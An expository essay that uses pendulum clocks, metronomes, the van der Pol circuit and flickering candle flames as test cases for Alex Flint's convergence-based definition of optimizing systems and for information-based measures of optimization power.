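# Self-Sustained Oscillators as Test Cases for Convergence-Based Definitions of Optimization

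## How self-sustained oscillators settle into a rhythm

A self-sustained oscillator uses a steady source of power to keep up a periodic motion, and that motion controls when the energy is supplied. The best-known example is the pendulum clock. It is powered by a slowly sinking weight that has no rhythm of its own, but the pendulum swings at a constant rate and to a constant height until the weight has no room left to fall. Metronomes work in much the same way, as do some electronic circuits, including one that the Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol studied in the 1920s. If a knock makes the pendulum of a running clock swing too wide, the swing shrinks back to its usual size, and if a knock makes the swing slightly too narrow, it grows back. Some definitions of optimization rest on this kind of recovery. Alex Flint, for one, calls a system "optimizing" if it tends towards a small set of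 target states from a larger set of starting states, despite disturbances along the way. Deciding whether a clock is optimizing in this sense requires some mechanics, because a clock recovers from some disturbances but not others.

In *Self-oscillation*, a long review of the physics, Jenkins (2011) distinguishes self-sustained oscillators from resonators, which need a push that already has a rhythm. The wind makes the wires of an aeolian harp sound because vortices peel away from each wire at a frequency that depends on the wind speed and the wire's thickness, and the wire rings loudly only when that frequency is near one of its own. A violin string, by contrast, vibrates under a bow that moves at a steady speed. The bow's grip weakens as the string slips faster against it, so the bow pulls hard while the string moves along with it and only weakly while the string flies back. Over a whole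 vibration the bow does net work on the string, and drawing it faster makes the same note louder. A clock is also a self-sustained oscillator, since its falling weight does not have to be tuned to the pendulum.

### Three pendulums in state space

A pendulum's angle and angular velocity (how fast the angle is changing) determine what it will do next. All possible pairs of these two values make up the pendulum's state space. As the pendulum moves, its state traces a curve through that space. *The pendulum clock* (Denny, 2002) describes this curve for a pendulum without friction, one with friction, and one driven by a clock mechanism.

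For small swings, the frictionless pendulum obeys θ'' + ω²θ = 0, where θ is the angle, each prime marks a rate of change with time, and ω depends only on gravity and the pendulum's length. Its curve is an ellipse, which it traces repeatedly. A pendulum that starts with a swing of 3° keeps that swing, and a knock that widens the swing to 5° leaves it at 5° from then on. The ellipses are nested and fill the space, and a pendulum on one does not drift towards another. The frictionless pendulum therefore has a regular rhythm but does not converge to an attractor, which is a set of states that a system tends towards, and stays near, from all nearby starting states.

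Friction adds a term proportional to the velocity: θ'' + bθ' + ω²θ = 0. The ellipse becomes a spiral that winds inwards to a single point, where the pendulum hangs straight down, motionless. This point is a fixed point, the simplest kind of attractor. A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl also approaches a fixed point. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction, and the pendulum's basin includes every starting state.

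With a clock mechanism added, the curve spirals towards a closed loop instead of down to rest. It winds inwards from a wide swing and outwards from a narrower one, approaching the same loop in both cases. This loop is a limit cycle, an isolated closed orbit, meaning that no other closed orbit lies right beside it. Nearby motions approach this limit cycle, though some limit cycles repel them. The frictionless pendulum has no limit cycle because none of its closed orbits is isolated. Denny computed an example with friction and pushes far stronger than in any real clock, so that the spiral would be visible in a drawing. A one-metre pendulum released at 10° wound in to a slightly lopsided loop that reached about 9.1° on one side and 8.2° on the other; his formula for the amplitude gives 8.3°.

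In a real clock, the orbit closes only in the pendulum's angle and velocity. The driving weight is a little lower after each swing, so the clock as a whole never returns to an earlier state, and someone has to wind it after about a week.

### One cycle of an escapement

The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens designed the first pendulum clock known for certain, which the clockmaker Coster built in 1656. The escapement keeps such a clock running by releasing the gear train one tooth at a time and pushing the pendulum as it does so. *Synchronization of clocks and metronomes* (Goldsztein, Nadeau and Strogatz, 2020) describes how the deadbeat escapement, developed by the London clockmaker George Graham in 1721, works. A weight hanging from a cord wound round an axle turns the axle and a toothed wheel with it. The anchor, a curved piece of metal above the wheel, is rigidly joined to the pendulum,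 so the two rock together. An arm on each side of the anchor reaches down among the teeth and ends in a pallet.

When the pendulum is near one end of its swing, a tooth rests against the face of one pallet and stops the wheel from turning, which is called locking. The pallet's face is an arc of a circle centred on the pivot, so the tooth presses straight towards the pivot and has no turning effect on the pendulum, which slows, stops and starts back. The pallet then slides along under the tooth until the tooth reaches the pallet's end and slips free, always at the same angle. The end of the pallet is slanted, so as the tooth leaves, driven by the weight, it pushes the pallet in the direction the pendulum is already moving. This push, called the impulse, is the only time in the half-cycle when the pendulum gains energy. The wheel then jumps forward until another tooth strikes the opposite pallet,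 which makes a tick and locks the wheel again. The same sequence happens on the return swing, so the pendulum gets two pushes per cycle and loses energy between them to friction at the pivot and in the air.

The pendulum sets the clock's timing. Hoyng (2015) stresses in *Dynamics and performance of clock pendulums* that an escapement has no frequency of its own. The force it delivers depends on the pendulum's position, not on the time, so if the pendulum is late, the push is late too. In the older recoil escapement, according to Denny, one of the two pushes in each cycle speeds the pendulum up and the other slows it down, and the clock runs as long as the push that speeds it up is larger.

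A metronome has the same kind of escapement, but a wound spring drives it instead of a weight. A small weight that slides along the rod sets the tempo. Everything in the next few paragraphs also applies to metronomes.

### Why the swing returns to one size

The recovery of the swing follows from simple bookkeeping. Let E(n) be the pendulum's energy at the start of its nth cycle, just after a push, and for simplicity count the two pushes of a cycle as one. During the cycle friction takes away a fixed fraction of the energy and leaves rE(n). Then the escapement adds a fixed amount e:

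E(n+1) = rE(n) + e, with r = exp(−2π/Q).

The quality factor, Q, is a standard measure of how slowly an oscillator runs down when nothing drives it. The higher the Q, the smaller the loss per cycle. The energy stops changing when the loss equals the gain, which happens at E* = e/(1 − r). Subtracting E* from both sides gives E(n+1) − E* = r(E(n) − E*), so any departure from E*, above or below, shrinks by the factor r in every cycle.

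For Q = 100, r is about 0.939 and E* is about 16.4 times the energy of one push. If a knock doubles the pendulum's usual energy, it loses about two pushes' worth in the next cycle and gains one, so its energy falls. If it has half its usual energy, it loses about half a push's worth and gains one, so its energy rises. An excess halves about every 11 cycles, so about a thousandth of it is left after 110 cycles. The swing settles at the size where energy loss and supply balance, without any sensor in the clock comparing it with a reference value.

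Hoyng derives the same law in continuous form by averaging the pendulum's full equation of motion over each swing. The square of the amplitude λ is proportional to the energy and changes at the rate −2ελ² plus a constant, where ε measures friction and 2ε equals 1/Q in his units. The constant depends on the torque of the escapement and the angle at which that torque reverses.

A Q of 100 simplifies the arithmetic, but the pendulum of a good longcase clock has a much higher Q. Denny estimates its friction from the energy the weight supplies, assuming a one-metre pendulum with a swing of 3°, a weight that sinks one metre in a week, and wheelwork that passes on a quarter of the energy. His result corresponds to a Q of about 165. This looks too low, because the calculation treats each push as if it met a pendulum at rest. A push adds far more energy to a pendulum that is already moving, so the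 week's supply of energy allows only much smaller pushes, which balance much weaker friction. Correcting this gives a Q near 10,000 under the same assumptions. The higher figure agrees better with Denny's own remark that an unpowered longcase pendulum goes on swinging for a few hours, and it matches the friction in one of Hoyng's examples. At a Q of 10,000, an excess of energy takes about 1,100 cycles to halve, or about 37 minutes.

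The fixed energy per push is also an idealization, and the result doesn't depend on it. Denny's model adds a fixed amount to the pendulum's speed instead of its energy: x(n+1) = rx(n) + k, where x is the speed at the bottom of the swing, k is the gain from the push, and r is the fraction of the speed (not energy) that remains after a cycle. Milburn (2020), in *The thermodynamics of clocks*, models an escapement that also does more work on a wider swing. In both models the energy supplied grows with the amplitude, but the energy lost grows with its square, so the two still balance at one size of swing and the pendulum still returns to it. It returns about half as fast, so at Q = 100 a small excess would take about 22 cycles to halve instead of 11.

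What the energy map leaves out is more serious. Put E(0) = 0 into it and the clock starts by itself, since the first push arrives whether or not the pendulum is moving. A real clock at rest stays at rest. The tooth slips free only when the pendulum reaches the release angle, and a swing too small to reach it gets no push and dies away. In Hoyng's model the amplitude has to exceed the angle at which the torque reverses, and below a certain driving torque no swing can keep itself up at all. D'Aniello and Oliveira (2019), in *Huygens synchronisation of three clocks equidistant from each other*, work with an older model by the Soviet physicist Aleksandr Andronov, in which the edge of the basin can be written down exactly. Dry friction, the kind between rubbing metal parts, costs the pendulum a speed of 4μ per cycle, where μ is the friction coefficient, and the escapement then adds a fixed kinetic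 energy h²/2. The speed just after each push obeys

v(n+1) = √((v(n) − 4μ)² + h²),

and it settles at v* = h²/(8μ) + 2μ from every starting speed above 4μ. Below that speed friction stops the pendulum before it comes round to the next push. A real pendulum clock therefore has two attractors, the usual swing and standing still, and a hard enough knock against the motion can move it from the basin of one into the basin of the other.

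### The van der Pol oscillator

Van der Pol's circuit also converges on a limit cycle, but it needs no starting push. A coil and a capacitor joined together make the electrical counterpart of a frictionless pendulum, with current and voltage swinging to and fro. Van der Pol added a vacuum tube to feed energy in; a present-day version uses a tunnel diode, a component in which, over a certain range, the current falls as the voltage rises. With x for the voltage, in suitable units, the circuit obeys

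x'' − m(1 − x²)x' + x = 0,

where m is a positive number that measures how strongly the added component acts. The middle term takes the place of friction. In the damped pendulum the coefficient of the velocity was a positive constant b. Here it is −m(1 − x²), and its sign depends on x. While x lies between −1 and 1 the coefficient is negative, so the term pushes along with the motion and feeds energy in. Physicists call this negative damping. Outside that range the coefficient is positive and the term drains energy as ordinary friction does. A small oscillation spends all its time in the region that feeds it and grows. A large one passes through the draining region at each end of its swing and loses more there than it gains in the middle.

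For small m a short calculation finds where the two effects cancel. The energy, (x² + x'²)/2, changes at the rate m(1 − x²)x'². Over one cycle the motion hardly differs from x = r cos t, where r now stands for the amplitude. On average x'² is then r²/2 and x²x'² is r⁴/8, so the energy r²/2 changes at the rate m(r²/2 − r⁴/8). Dividing by r gives the amplitude law

r' = (m/2) r (1 − r²/4),

which Jenkins also derives. The right-hand side is positive for amplitudes below 2 and negative above. With m = 0.1, two oscillators that start on opposite sides of the limit cycle behave as follows; 50 units of time are about eight cycles.

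| Time | Amplitude, starting from 0.5 | Amplitude, starting from 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2.35 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 2.11 |
| 30 | 1.51 | 2.04 |
| 40 | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 1.91 | 2.01 |

The amplitude law also allows r = 0, a circuit at rest, but that state is unstable. Any stray voltage grows until the amplitude is near 2. The basin of the limit cycle therefore contains every state except exact rest. The basin of a clock's swing excludes small swings too, so a pendulum pushed too gently comes to rest. Goldsztein and colleagues note that some models of the metronome replace the escapement with a damping term of van der Pol's kind. This makes calculation easier, but a metronome in such a model would start by itself, whereas a real one needs a push.

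When m is large, the voltage changes slowly for most of the cycle and then jumps, and the period stretches to about 1.6m in the same units. Van der Pol called these relaxation oscillations, and he and his colleague Johannes van der Mark used three coupled relaxation oscillators as an electrical model of the heartbeat. Although the motion is much less smooth than a pendulum's, large and small starting values still lead to the same limit cycle.

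### What a disturbance leaves behind

So far, "returning" has meant that a disturbed oscillator returns to the same loop in state space. It does not also return to the phase, or position along its cycle, that it would have had without the disturbance.

The equations of a self-sustained oscillator do not depend on the time of day, so if a motion satisfies them, the same motion delayed by half a second does too. As a result, nothing pulls an oscillator that has slipped along its limit cycle back to where it would have been. If someone catches a clock's pendulum at the top of its swing, holds it for half a second and lets go, the pendulum swings as widely as before, but the clock stays half a second slow. This is an odd sort of recovery for a device meant to show the time, since its owner would mind the lost half-second more than a slightly wider swing.

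A disturbance that moves the pendulum off its limit cycle usually changes both its amplitude and its phase. D'Aniello and Oliveira describe the standard way to track these changes. Each state in the basin has the same phase as the point on the limit cycle whose motion it eventually matches, and the states that share a phase form a curve called an isochron. Two oscillators that start on the same isochron will eventually swing exactly together, even if one started with a wide swing and the other with a narrow one. A knock generally moves the clock onto a different isochron, so the phase shift remains after the amplitude has returned to normal.

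Even a knock that only widens the swing makes a pendulum clock lose some time. Wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones, and Hoyng gives the slowing as a fraction λ²/16 of the rate, where λ is the amplitude in radians. Suppose a knock doubles the energy of a two-second pendulum with a 3° swing and a Q of 10,000. The swing returns to normal after a few hours, but the clock has permanently lost about half a second from this effect alone.

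Random noise also affects amplitude and phase differently. In Milburn's model of an escapement subject to thermal noise, friction and the escapement's pushes keep the amplitude near its usual value, while small errors in the phase accumulate as a random walk. This random walk is slower on a larger limit cycle, and Milburn finds it far too slow to matter for an ordinary pendulum clock at room temperature.

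Something outside the oscillator can hold the phase in place, and the influence can be very weak, precisely because there is no restoring force for it to overcome. In 1665 Huygens hung two pendulum clocks from a board that rested on the backs of two chairs. However he started them, Goldsztein and colleagues report, within about thirty minutes the pendulums were swinging in opposite directions, towards each other and then apart. Metronomes on a light rolling platform tend to fall into step instead, all leaning the same way. For two identical clocks on a rigid wall, D'Aniello and Oliveira give the difference in phase from one cycle to the next as

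φ(n+1) = φ(n) + ε sin φ(n),

with ε a very small number that reflects how faintly the knock of one escapement reaches the other clock. A difference of half a cycle attracts and a difference of zero repels. This attractor belongs to the pair. It fixes how the clocks stand to each other, and the two together can still run as late as one likes.

### Candles, steady and flickering

A candle flame is often cited alongside the clock as an example of a process that maintains itself, but in still air it is closer to a fixed point than to a limit cycle. Wax vapour and oxygen flow through it constantly, while its temperature, size and internal oxygen level stay roughly the same, so it has no rhythm to return to. Only a flickering flame is a candidate for a limit cycle.

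Kitahata, Taguchi and colleagues (2009), in *Oscillation and Synchronization in the Combustion of Candles*, found that one candle burns stably while three burning together oscillate. Gergely, Sándor and colleagues (2022), in *Flickering candle flames and their collective behavior*, tested more arrangements. They tied candles 8 mm thick into triangles, rows, rings and compact bundles, filmed the flames at 250 or 1,000 frames a second, and counted the pixels the flame filled in each frame. They also used a light sensor as a second method. For some runs, they put the candles in a tube 15 cm wide and controlled the mixture of oxygen and nitrogen flowing through it. They repeated every experiment at least five times.

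| Candles | Oxygen | Behaviour of the flame |
|---|---|---|
| One | 21% (ordinary air) | steady |
| One | 70% | flickers at 11.54 Hz |
| Three, in a triangle | 21% | flickers at about 10 Hz |
| Fourteen, in a ring | 21% | flickers at 8.05 Hz |
| Fourteen, in a ring | 90% | weak fluctuation, no regular flicker |

The table lists the same single candle as both kinds of system, and only the gas around it differs. At the other extreme, the flicker stopped below 17% oxygen and the flame went out below 15%. The flow of gas did not set the rhythm. When the experimenters doubled the flow, the average frequency of the three-candle bundle went from 10.19 Hz to 10.36 Hz, a difference within the scatter of the measurements. This fits the definition of a self-sustained oscillator, which requires a steady supply and a rhythm that the supply does not impose.

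Gergely and colleagues model the flame with equations for its temperature and the oxygen concentration inside it. Burning heats the flame and uses up oxygen, and it speeds up steeply as the temperature rises. Meanwhile, the flame loses heat and fresh oxygen enters. Depending on the parameters, the equations have a stable fixed point, which corresponds to a steady flame, or a limit cycle, which corresponds to flicker. In an earlier version proposed by Kitahata's group, the frequency rises with the number of candles. In the measurements, it falls for rings and compact bundles (rows show no clear trend), and *Frequency and Phase Characteristics of Candle Flame Oscillation* (2019) also reports a fall. Gergely and colleagues therefore let the flame's volume, as well as its fuel supply, grow with the number of candles, and the revised equations reproduce the fall in frequency.

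A neighbouring bundle can also shift the phase of the flicker. Two bundles flickered together when they were less than about 3 cm apart, and in alternation when they were more than about 4 cm apart. These measurements cover frequencies and synchronization but not how fast a flame recovers its flicker after a puff of air, so the evidence for a limit cycle is less direct than for a clock. It comes from the regular rhythm under a steady supply, the synchronization, and the fit of a model with adjustable constants.

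Aravind and Tiwari (2021) built a table-top lamp that makes the switch between steady burning and flickering easy to see. It is a sealed glass vial of ethanol with wicks in it, and its behavior depends on the amount of fuel and the number of wicks. It is still unclear exactly what oscillates in such a flame. *Oscillation and collective behavior in convective flows* (2021), a follow-up by the Gergely group, raises the possibility that the flame's only role is to make hot air rise, and that the flicker is an instability of the rising air. In that case the limit cycle would be in the airflow, and the burning would power it, much as the sinking weight powers the clock.

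## What convergence-based definitions require, and whether a clock meets them

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, applies the word "optimizing" to whole physical systems rather than to a part within them. An optimizing system tends to evolve "towards one of a set of configurations", which Flint calls the target configuration set, from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must still tend toward the same target set when perturbed. A "configuration" here is a complete state of the system.

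One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess, say 1.0, and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess with a slightly different number while the program is running, the next few steps correct it and the program ends with the same answer. Billiard balls rolling on a table are a counterexample. They also come to rest, but if someone moves one while they are rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so there is no target set to which they return.

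Flint's wording of the definition varies across the essay, and some of the differences matter for a clock. The introduction describes the behavior of "some part of the universe", which could be a pendulum alone. The summary describes a physically closed system, which must include the weight that drives the clock if the clock is running. The introduction and the conclusion call the target set small or narrow. The formal definition requires only that the basin be larger than the target set, so a target set containing all but one of the basin's states would satisfy it. Only the formal definition includes the words "one of".

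### A target that keeps moving

Flint's remarks on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change by a fixed rule, cover the case of a clock's pendulum, which, unlike a ball in a valley, never settles in one state. He describes a limit cycle as a system that ends up looping stably through a sequence of states, all of them in the target configuration set. For the clock, that set is the whole loop in state space. The phrase "one of a set of configurations" suggests settling in a single state, but here it has to mean that the pendulum is always in some state of the set, possibly a different one at every moment.

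Two of his other examples fit this reading. A tree grows towards its full size, and Flint counts every full-sized tree as a target, however its branches are arranged. A living tree of that size still sheds leaves and grows new ones, so it too moves within its target set. The universe as a whole evolves towards thermal equilibrium and then, in Flint's description, cycles through configurations of maximum disorder. He says the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one, because these configurations make up nearly all there are, not because they keep changing.

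In 2021 two researchers applied Flint's terms to the Game of Life and defined precisely the difference between reaching a target and staying in it. The Game of Life is John Conway's grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A target is a set of board states, called a property. A computation *achieves* a property if it enters the set at some step, and *fixes* it if it stays in the set from some step onwards. In these terms, a clock with a two-second pendulum achieves "the pendulum is at the left end of its usual swing" every two seconds but never fixes it. The researchers also show how to turn such a property into one that lasts, by adding every state that the set's members lead to. Applied to the left end of the swing, this produces the complete loop, which is the same target set that Flint's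 remark on limit cycles gives.

*Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) defines an oscillator as a pattern that repeats itself after a fixed number of generations, its period. The title means that the game has oscillators of every period. The 2021 Game of Life study calls a pattern robust for a property if it achieves that property in every one of a chosen collection of contexts, where a context is whatever else is on the board. An oscillator is robust in this sense for any stage of its own cycle when the collection contains only the empty board. Nothing there disturbs the pattern, so its robustness means only that it repeats.

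The blinker, a row of three live cells that turns from horizontal to vertical and back, shows that a pattern can repeat without being able to recover from a disturbance. If someone deletes a cell at one end of the row, the other two die at the next step and the board is empty. This makes the blinker a poor model of a clock, even though both are called oscillators. The researchers liken a glider, a pattern that travels across the board, to Flint's example of a satellite in orbit. They do not count it as an optimizing system, because a collision sends it off course permanently. They do count the eater, a stationary pattern that can absorb a glider and regain its shape, and liken it to Flint's example of a ball in a valley. A clock belongs with the eater because it recovers from a knock, although it returns to a motion rather than a fixed shape.

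### A target smaller than the basin

The requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin excludes bottle caps. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions of optimization would include them, since a cap keeps water in a bottle and there are far fewer ways for the water to be inside than for it to be anywhere. Flint replies that nothing brings back a molecule that gets out, so the basin contains only the arrangements with the water inside and is the same as the target set.

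A frictionless pendulum resembles the bottle cap. If its swing starts between 2.9° and 3.1°, it stays in that range forever, but a pendulum that starts outside the range never enters it. A clock with a usual swing of 3° also enters the range when it starts at 2.5° or 5°. Its basin excludes swings too small to release the escapement, which die away, but is still much larger than the range it enters.

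The clock can reach its target only if the target is a band around the exact loop. The excess energy after a knock never quite vanishes, so the pendulum approaches the loop without reaching it, but it does enter a band of finite width. At a Q of 100, a pendulum that starts with double its usual energy is within 1% of its usual energy after about 73 cycles.

Whoever describes a system chooses its basin and target set, and one reader of Flint's essay found this choice too free. She argued that the bottle's basin could just as well include arrangements with some of the water outside. The target set would then be smaller than the basin, but in her version the bottle would count as an optimizing system only if the molecules outside eventually moved in, whatever the sizes of the sets. They would not do so with an ordinary cap, but they would with a special cap that let molecules through only inwards.

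The same freedom allows an odd description of a clock. Flint accepts target sets with separate parts, such as the several low points of a valley. Someone could therefore include both the usual swing and standing still in the clock's target set, and let the basin be every state of the pendulum. A knock that stopped the clock would then count as a disturbance it recovered from. Nothing in the definition excludes this, but people leave the stopped state out of the target set because they want clocks to run.

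### Knocks, thick oil and the right time

Flint's definition allows an optimizing system to fail under some disturbances. He proposes measuring its robustness by the number of dimensions along which it can be disturbed and the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each. He says that a system pushed beyond the edge of its basin "dies". A ball in a valley recovers from a change in position or speed, but not from being reshaped into a cube. Similarly, a clock recovers from a change in the size of its pendulum's swing, but not from a bent pendulum rod or a broken gear tooth.

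The phase never recovers. This is not a problem when the target is the whole loop, which contains every phase, but it is when the target is showing the right time. Let d be the time on the dial minus the true time. In a clock that runs at exactly the right rate, d is constant. If someone moves the hands forward by ten minutes, d increases by ten minutes and stays there, because the clock does not pull d toward any particular value. On Flint's definition, a clock can therefore be an optimizing system with respect to the size of its swing but not with respect to showing the right time. Huygens's two clocks on a shared support have a further target, since their pendulums return to swinging in opposite directions, but that does not correct the dials either.

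In a review posted under the essay, a reader calls the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance will by definition still tend towards the target. Without the clause, the reader argues, the definition describes an ordinary attractor from dynamical systems theory. The reader also rejects Flint's suggestion that the theory may not cover attraction along only some of a system's dimensions, saying that such attraction is a standard part of the theory.

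The reviewer is clearly right about a knock, which changes only the pendulum's angle and velocity. For a change in the clock's parts, the answer depends on what the state includes. Suppose the oil thickens and doubles the friction. If each push still delivers the same energy, the pendulum settles at about half its old energy, and a swing of 3° shrinks to about 2.1°. It still converges, but outside the old target band. If the state consists only of angle and velocity, the thick oil is an outside disturbance that has moved the target. The clause then adds a requirement, because it demands the *same* target set, and the clock is not robust to thick oil. If the state includes everything inside the clock's case, a clock with thick oil was never in the basin of the 3° swing, and the clause is redundant again.

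### Why a satellite in orbit is a bad example

Flint contradicts himself about satellites. He first says that a satellite orbiting the Earth is not an optimizing system, because a small change in its position or velocity puts it into a different orbit and it does not return. Later, he gives "a satellite in orbit" as an example of a limit cycle whose states all lie in the target configuration set. If that were correct, the satellite would be an optimizing system.

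The mistake is in the later passage, as a short calculation shows. Under the pull of the planet alone, a satellite at distance r from the planet's centre with speed v obeys

v² = GM(2/r − 1/a),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass, and a is half the length of the elliptical orbit. On a circular orbit a equals r, so v² = GM/r. Now suppose a brief burst from an engine makes the satellite 1% faster in the direction it is already moving. Then v² is 1.0201 GM/r, and the equation gives a = 1.0205r. The new orbit is about 2% longer than the old one. The time for one revolution grows as a to the power 3/2, so it increases by about 3.1%, or nearly three minutes for a satellite that used to take ninety.

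Nothing drains the added energy, so the satellite stays on the new ellipse. A slightly smaller or larger burst would have put it on a slightly smaller or larger ellipse. Closed orbits lie side by side without gaps, as with a frictionless pendulum, and none attracts its neighbours. A limit cycle has to be isolated, and to serve as a target it has to be what LaValle (2020) describes in *Limit cycles*, a loop on which other motions converge. A clock has such a loop because its energy gains and losses balance at only one size of swing.

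The lasting effects of a disturbance also differ. A clock returns to its old period and loses no more time, whereas the satellite's period has changed, so it falls almost three minutes further behind its old timetable on every revolution.

A reader of the essay observed that air resistance slowly brings down a real satellite in low orbit, so it does tend towards a target, namely burnt wreckage on the ground. The same reader noted that a satellite with rockets to keep it in its orbit is an optimizing system for that orbit. Such a satellite could serve as an example of a limit cycle. Flint's general remark on limit cycles needs only a better example, such as a pendulum clock.

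### The weight runs out

If the state of a clock in a sealed room includes the position of its weight, the clock has no limit cycle, because the weight never rises again. Once the weight reaches the end of its fall, the swing dies away, so the clock approaches rest from every starting state. Under a literal reading of the definition, the clock's target is therefore to be stopped.

Flint admits that all his examples have this problem, since anything in a sealed chamber eventually uses up its power and decays. In that sense, he writes, "there are no optimizing systems at all". He does not think this a serious objection, because physicists routinely describe things as steady even though they will not last for ever, and he suggests two solutions. One is to assume that an outside source keeps the system supplied with power. The other is to set a time limit T and ask only whether the system tends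 towards its target until then.

If an outside source supplies the energy, the escapement delivers the same push in every cycle indefinitely. The clock's state is then just the pendulum's angle and velocity, and the limit cycle is exact. The van der Pol equation makes the same assumption about the circuit's power supply. But the system is then no longer closed, and Flint wants it closed so that no one credits an inert object with the results of optimization by something outside it. For the clock's swing this risk is small, because the weight pulls equally hard whatever the pendulum is doing and so cannot correct it. The risk is greater if the outside source is the owner, who winds the clock every week and also sets the hands. The dial would then return to the right time after a disturbance, but only because she had corrected it.

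With a time limit, the weight can count as part of the system. In a good longcase clock, an excess of energy halves in 37 minutes, and a week contains roughly 270 such intervals, so the pendulum has ample time to recover from most knocks. But if a knock comes an hour before the weight stops, about a third of the excess energy remains at the end. The definition must therefore also require that disturbances leave enough time for recovery. A metronome's spring pulls less strongly as it unwinds, so its swing shrinks a little over the run, and its target band must be wide enough to contain this drift.

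The clock meets the definition under either repair, but neither repair answers another objection from the comments, which is based on entropy. Entropy measures how many detailed arrangements of a system are compatible with what one knows about it, and in a closed system it does not fall. The objector concluded that no closed physical system can move from a larger set of states to a smaller one, if the states include every particle. Two identical clocks that start with swings of 2.5° and 5° end up swinging alike, but the one that started with the wider swing has left more heat in the air and the pivot, so their complete states still differ. The set of states gets smaller only if one tracks the pendulum and ignores the heat.

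### Scoring a state by its improbability

An older approach to optimization makes this selective attention part of its method. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a switch that the fate of the world depends on and whose position nobody knows. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about it, so by the second law of thermodynamics a bit of entropy must go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch but not the photon, so by their standards the world has become more orderly.

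Yudkowsky's measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and some way of measuring the size of a set of outcomes. It compares all the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one with all the outcomes there could have been:

optimization power = log₂ (size of the whole space ÷ size of the set ranked at least as high).

An outcome in the best millionth of the space scores about 20 bits. Each additional bit halves that fraction.

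Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, keeps this formula but does not tie it to a mind with preferences. His ordering of the states can use any criterion and allows ties. For probes that roll into a crater, lower is better, though neither the probes nor the crater prefer anything. He measures the size of a set by its prior probability, meaning how likely its states seemed beforehand. His example is three coin flips ranked by the number of heads. Only one of the eight equally likely results has three heads, so it scores 3 bits. Four of the eight have two or more heads, so a result with exactly two scores 1 bit. Altair calls this score absolute optimization. Relative optimization is the later state's score minus the earlier state's, so going from two heads to three is worth 2 bits.

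For a clock, the natural ordering ranks a state higher the closer its swing is to the usual size. A frictionless pendulum swinging 3° then gets the same absolute score as a clock with that swing. Both measures grade the state regardless of how the pendulum reached it or whether it would return to it, which is what Flint's definition is about. If both pendulums are knocked to 5°, only the clock eventually regains its score. Altair's relative measure counts that gain, but it gives an undisturbed clock no credit, because a state that recurs has the same rank as before.

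Yudkowsky adds a condition that the clock would fail. He remarks that if a coin always lands heads, there is no reason to say that it wants to land heads, since it is enough to say that it always does. In his view, talking about optimization is useful when someone can predict a narrow final result but not the steps that lead to it. A clock's steps are as easy to predict as its result, and a single equation gives both. He regards this as a condition on the observer's knowledge rather than on the physics, so it doesn't change how the measure is calculated.

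### How many bits a rhythm is worth

Flint gives no method for measuring how much smaller a target set is than its basin. Counting states will not work. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that an infinite target set and an infinite basin can have equally many members even when a system has plainly narrowed down its state. It proposes comparing the sets' probabilities instead, which means comparing areas if every state in some region of the plane is equally probable.

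The van der Pol circuit makes the comparison easy. When m is very small, its limit cycle is close to a circle of radius 2 in the plane of x and x'. Suppose the circuit can start anywhere in a disc of radius 4, and count it as having reached its target when its distance from the centre is between 1.95 and 2.05. The disc has an area of 16π and the ring an area of (2.05² − 1.95²)π = 0.4π. The ratio is 40, and log₂ 40 is about 5.3 bits. (At m = 0.1 the real loop departs from the circle by as much as 0.065, so the ring would have to follow the loop, but its area would hardly change.)

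A circuit with an ordinary resistor in place of the tunnel diode settles to rest. With the same tolerance, its target is a disc of radius 0.05 and area 0.0025π, so the ratio is 6,400, or 12.6 bits. By this measure, the resistor circuit optimizes more strongly than the oscillator. The difference of 7.3 bits is the information needed to specify the oscillator's phase, or where it is on the ring, because the ring has 160 times the area of the disc and log₂ 160 is 7.3. An oscillator would also gain those bits if an outside signal fixed its timing, because its state at any moment would lie in a small disc around the scheduled point.

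These numbers depend heavily on the tolerance. If the target extends a distance w on either side of the loop, the ratio is 2/w for the ring and 16/w² for the disc of radius w.

| Tolerance w | Bits for the ring | Bits for the point | Difference (phase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.005 | 8.6 | 19.3 | 10.6 |

Halving the tolerance adds one bit to the score for the ring and two to the score for the point, and neither score has an upper limit. The scores also depend on the starting region. The full basin of the van der Pol circuit has infinite area, so someone has to choose a bounded part of it, and a disc of radius 8 instead of 4 would add two bits to every score in the table.

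A clock's dead zone, by contrast, makes almost no difference. Suppose a clock's swing can be anything up to 10°, its escapement needs a swing of at least 2°, and its target is the band from 2.9° to 3.1°. The area of a region is proportional to the difference between the squares of its outer and inner amplitudes. The ratio of the starting region's area to the target's is therefore (100 − 4)/(9.61 − 8.41) = 80, or 6.3 bits, compared with 6.4 bits if the clock could start itself from rest.

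Equal probability is only one choice. Altair stresses that the more one knows about a system, the less surprising its outcomes are and the fewer bits they are worth. If someone knows that a clock has been running undisturbed all day and gives a 90% chance that its swing is within the band, finding it there is worth 0.15 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, uses a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if nobody acted. If the default for a clock is a pendulum that has no escapement and stopped long ago, the usual swing is extremely unlikely and its score is very high, even though the clock's motion is the same in all these cases.

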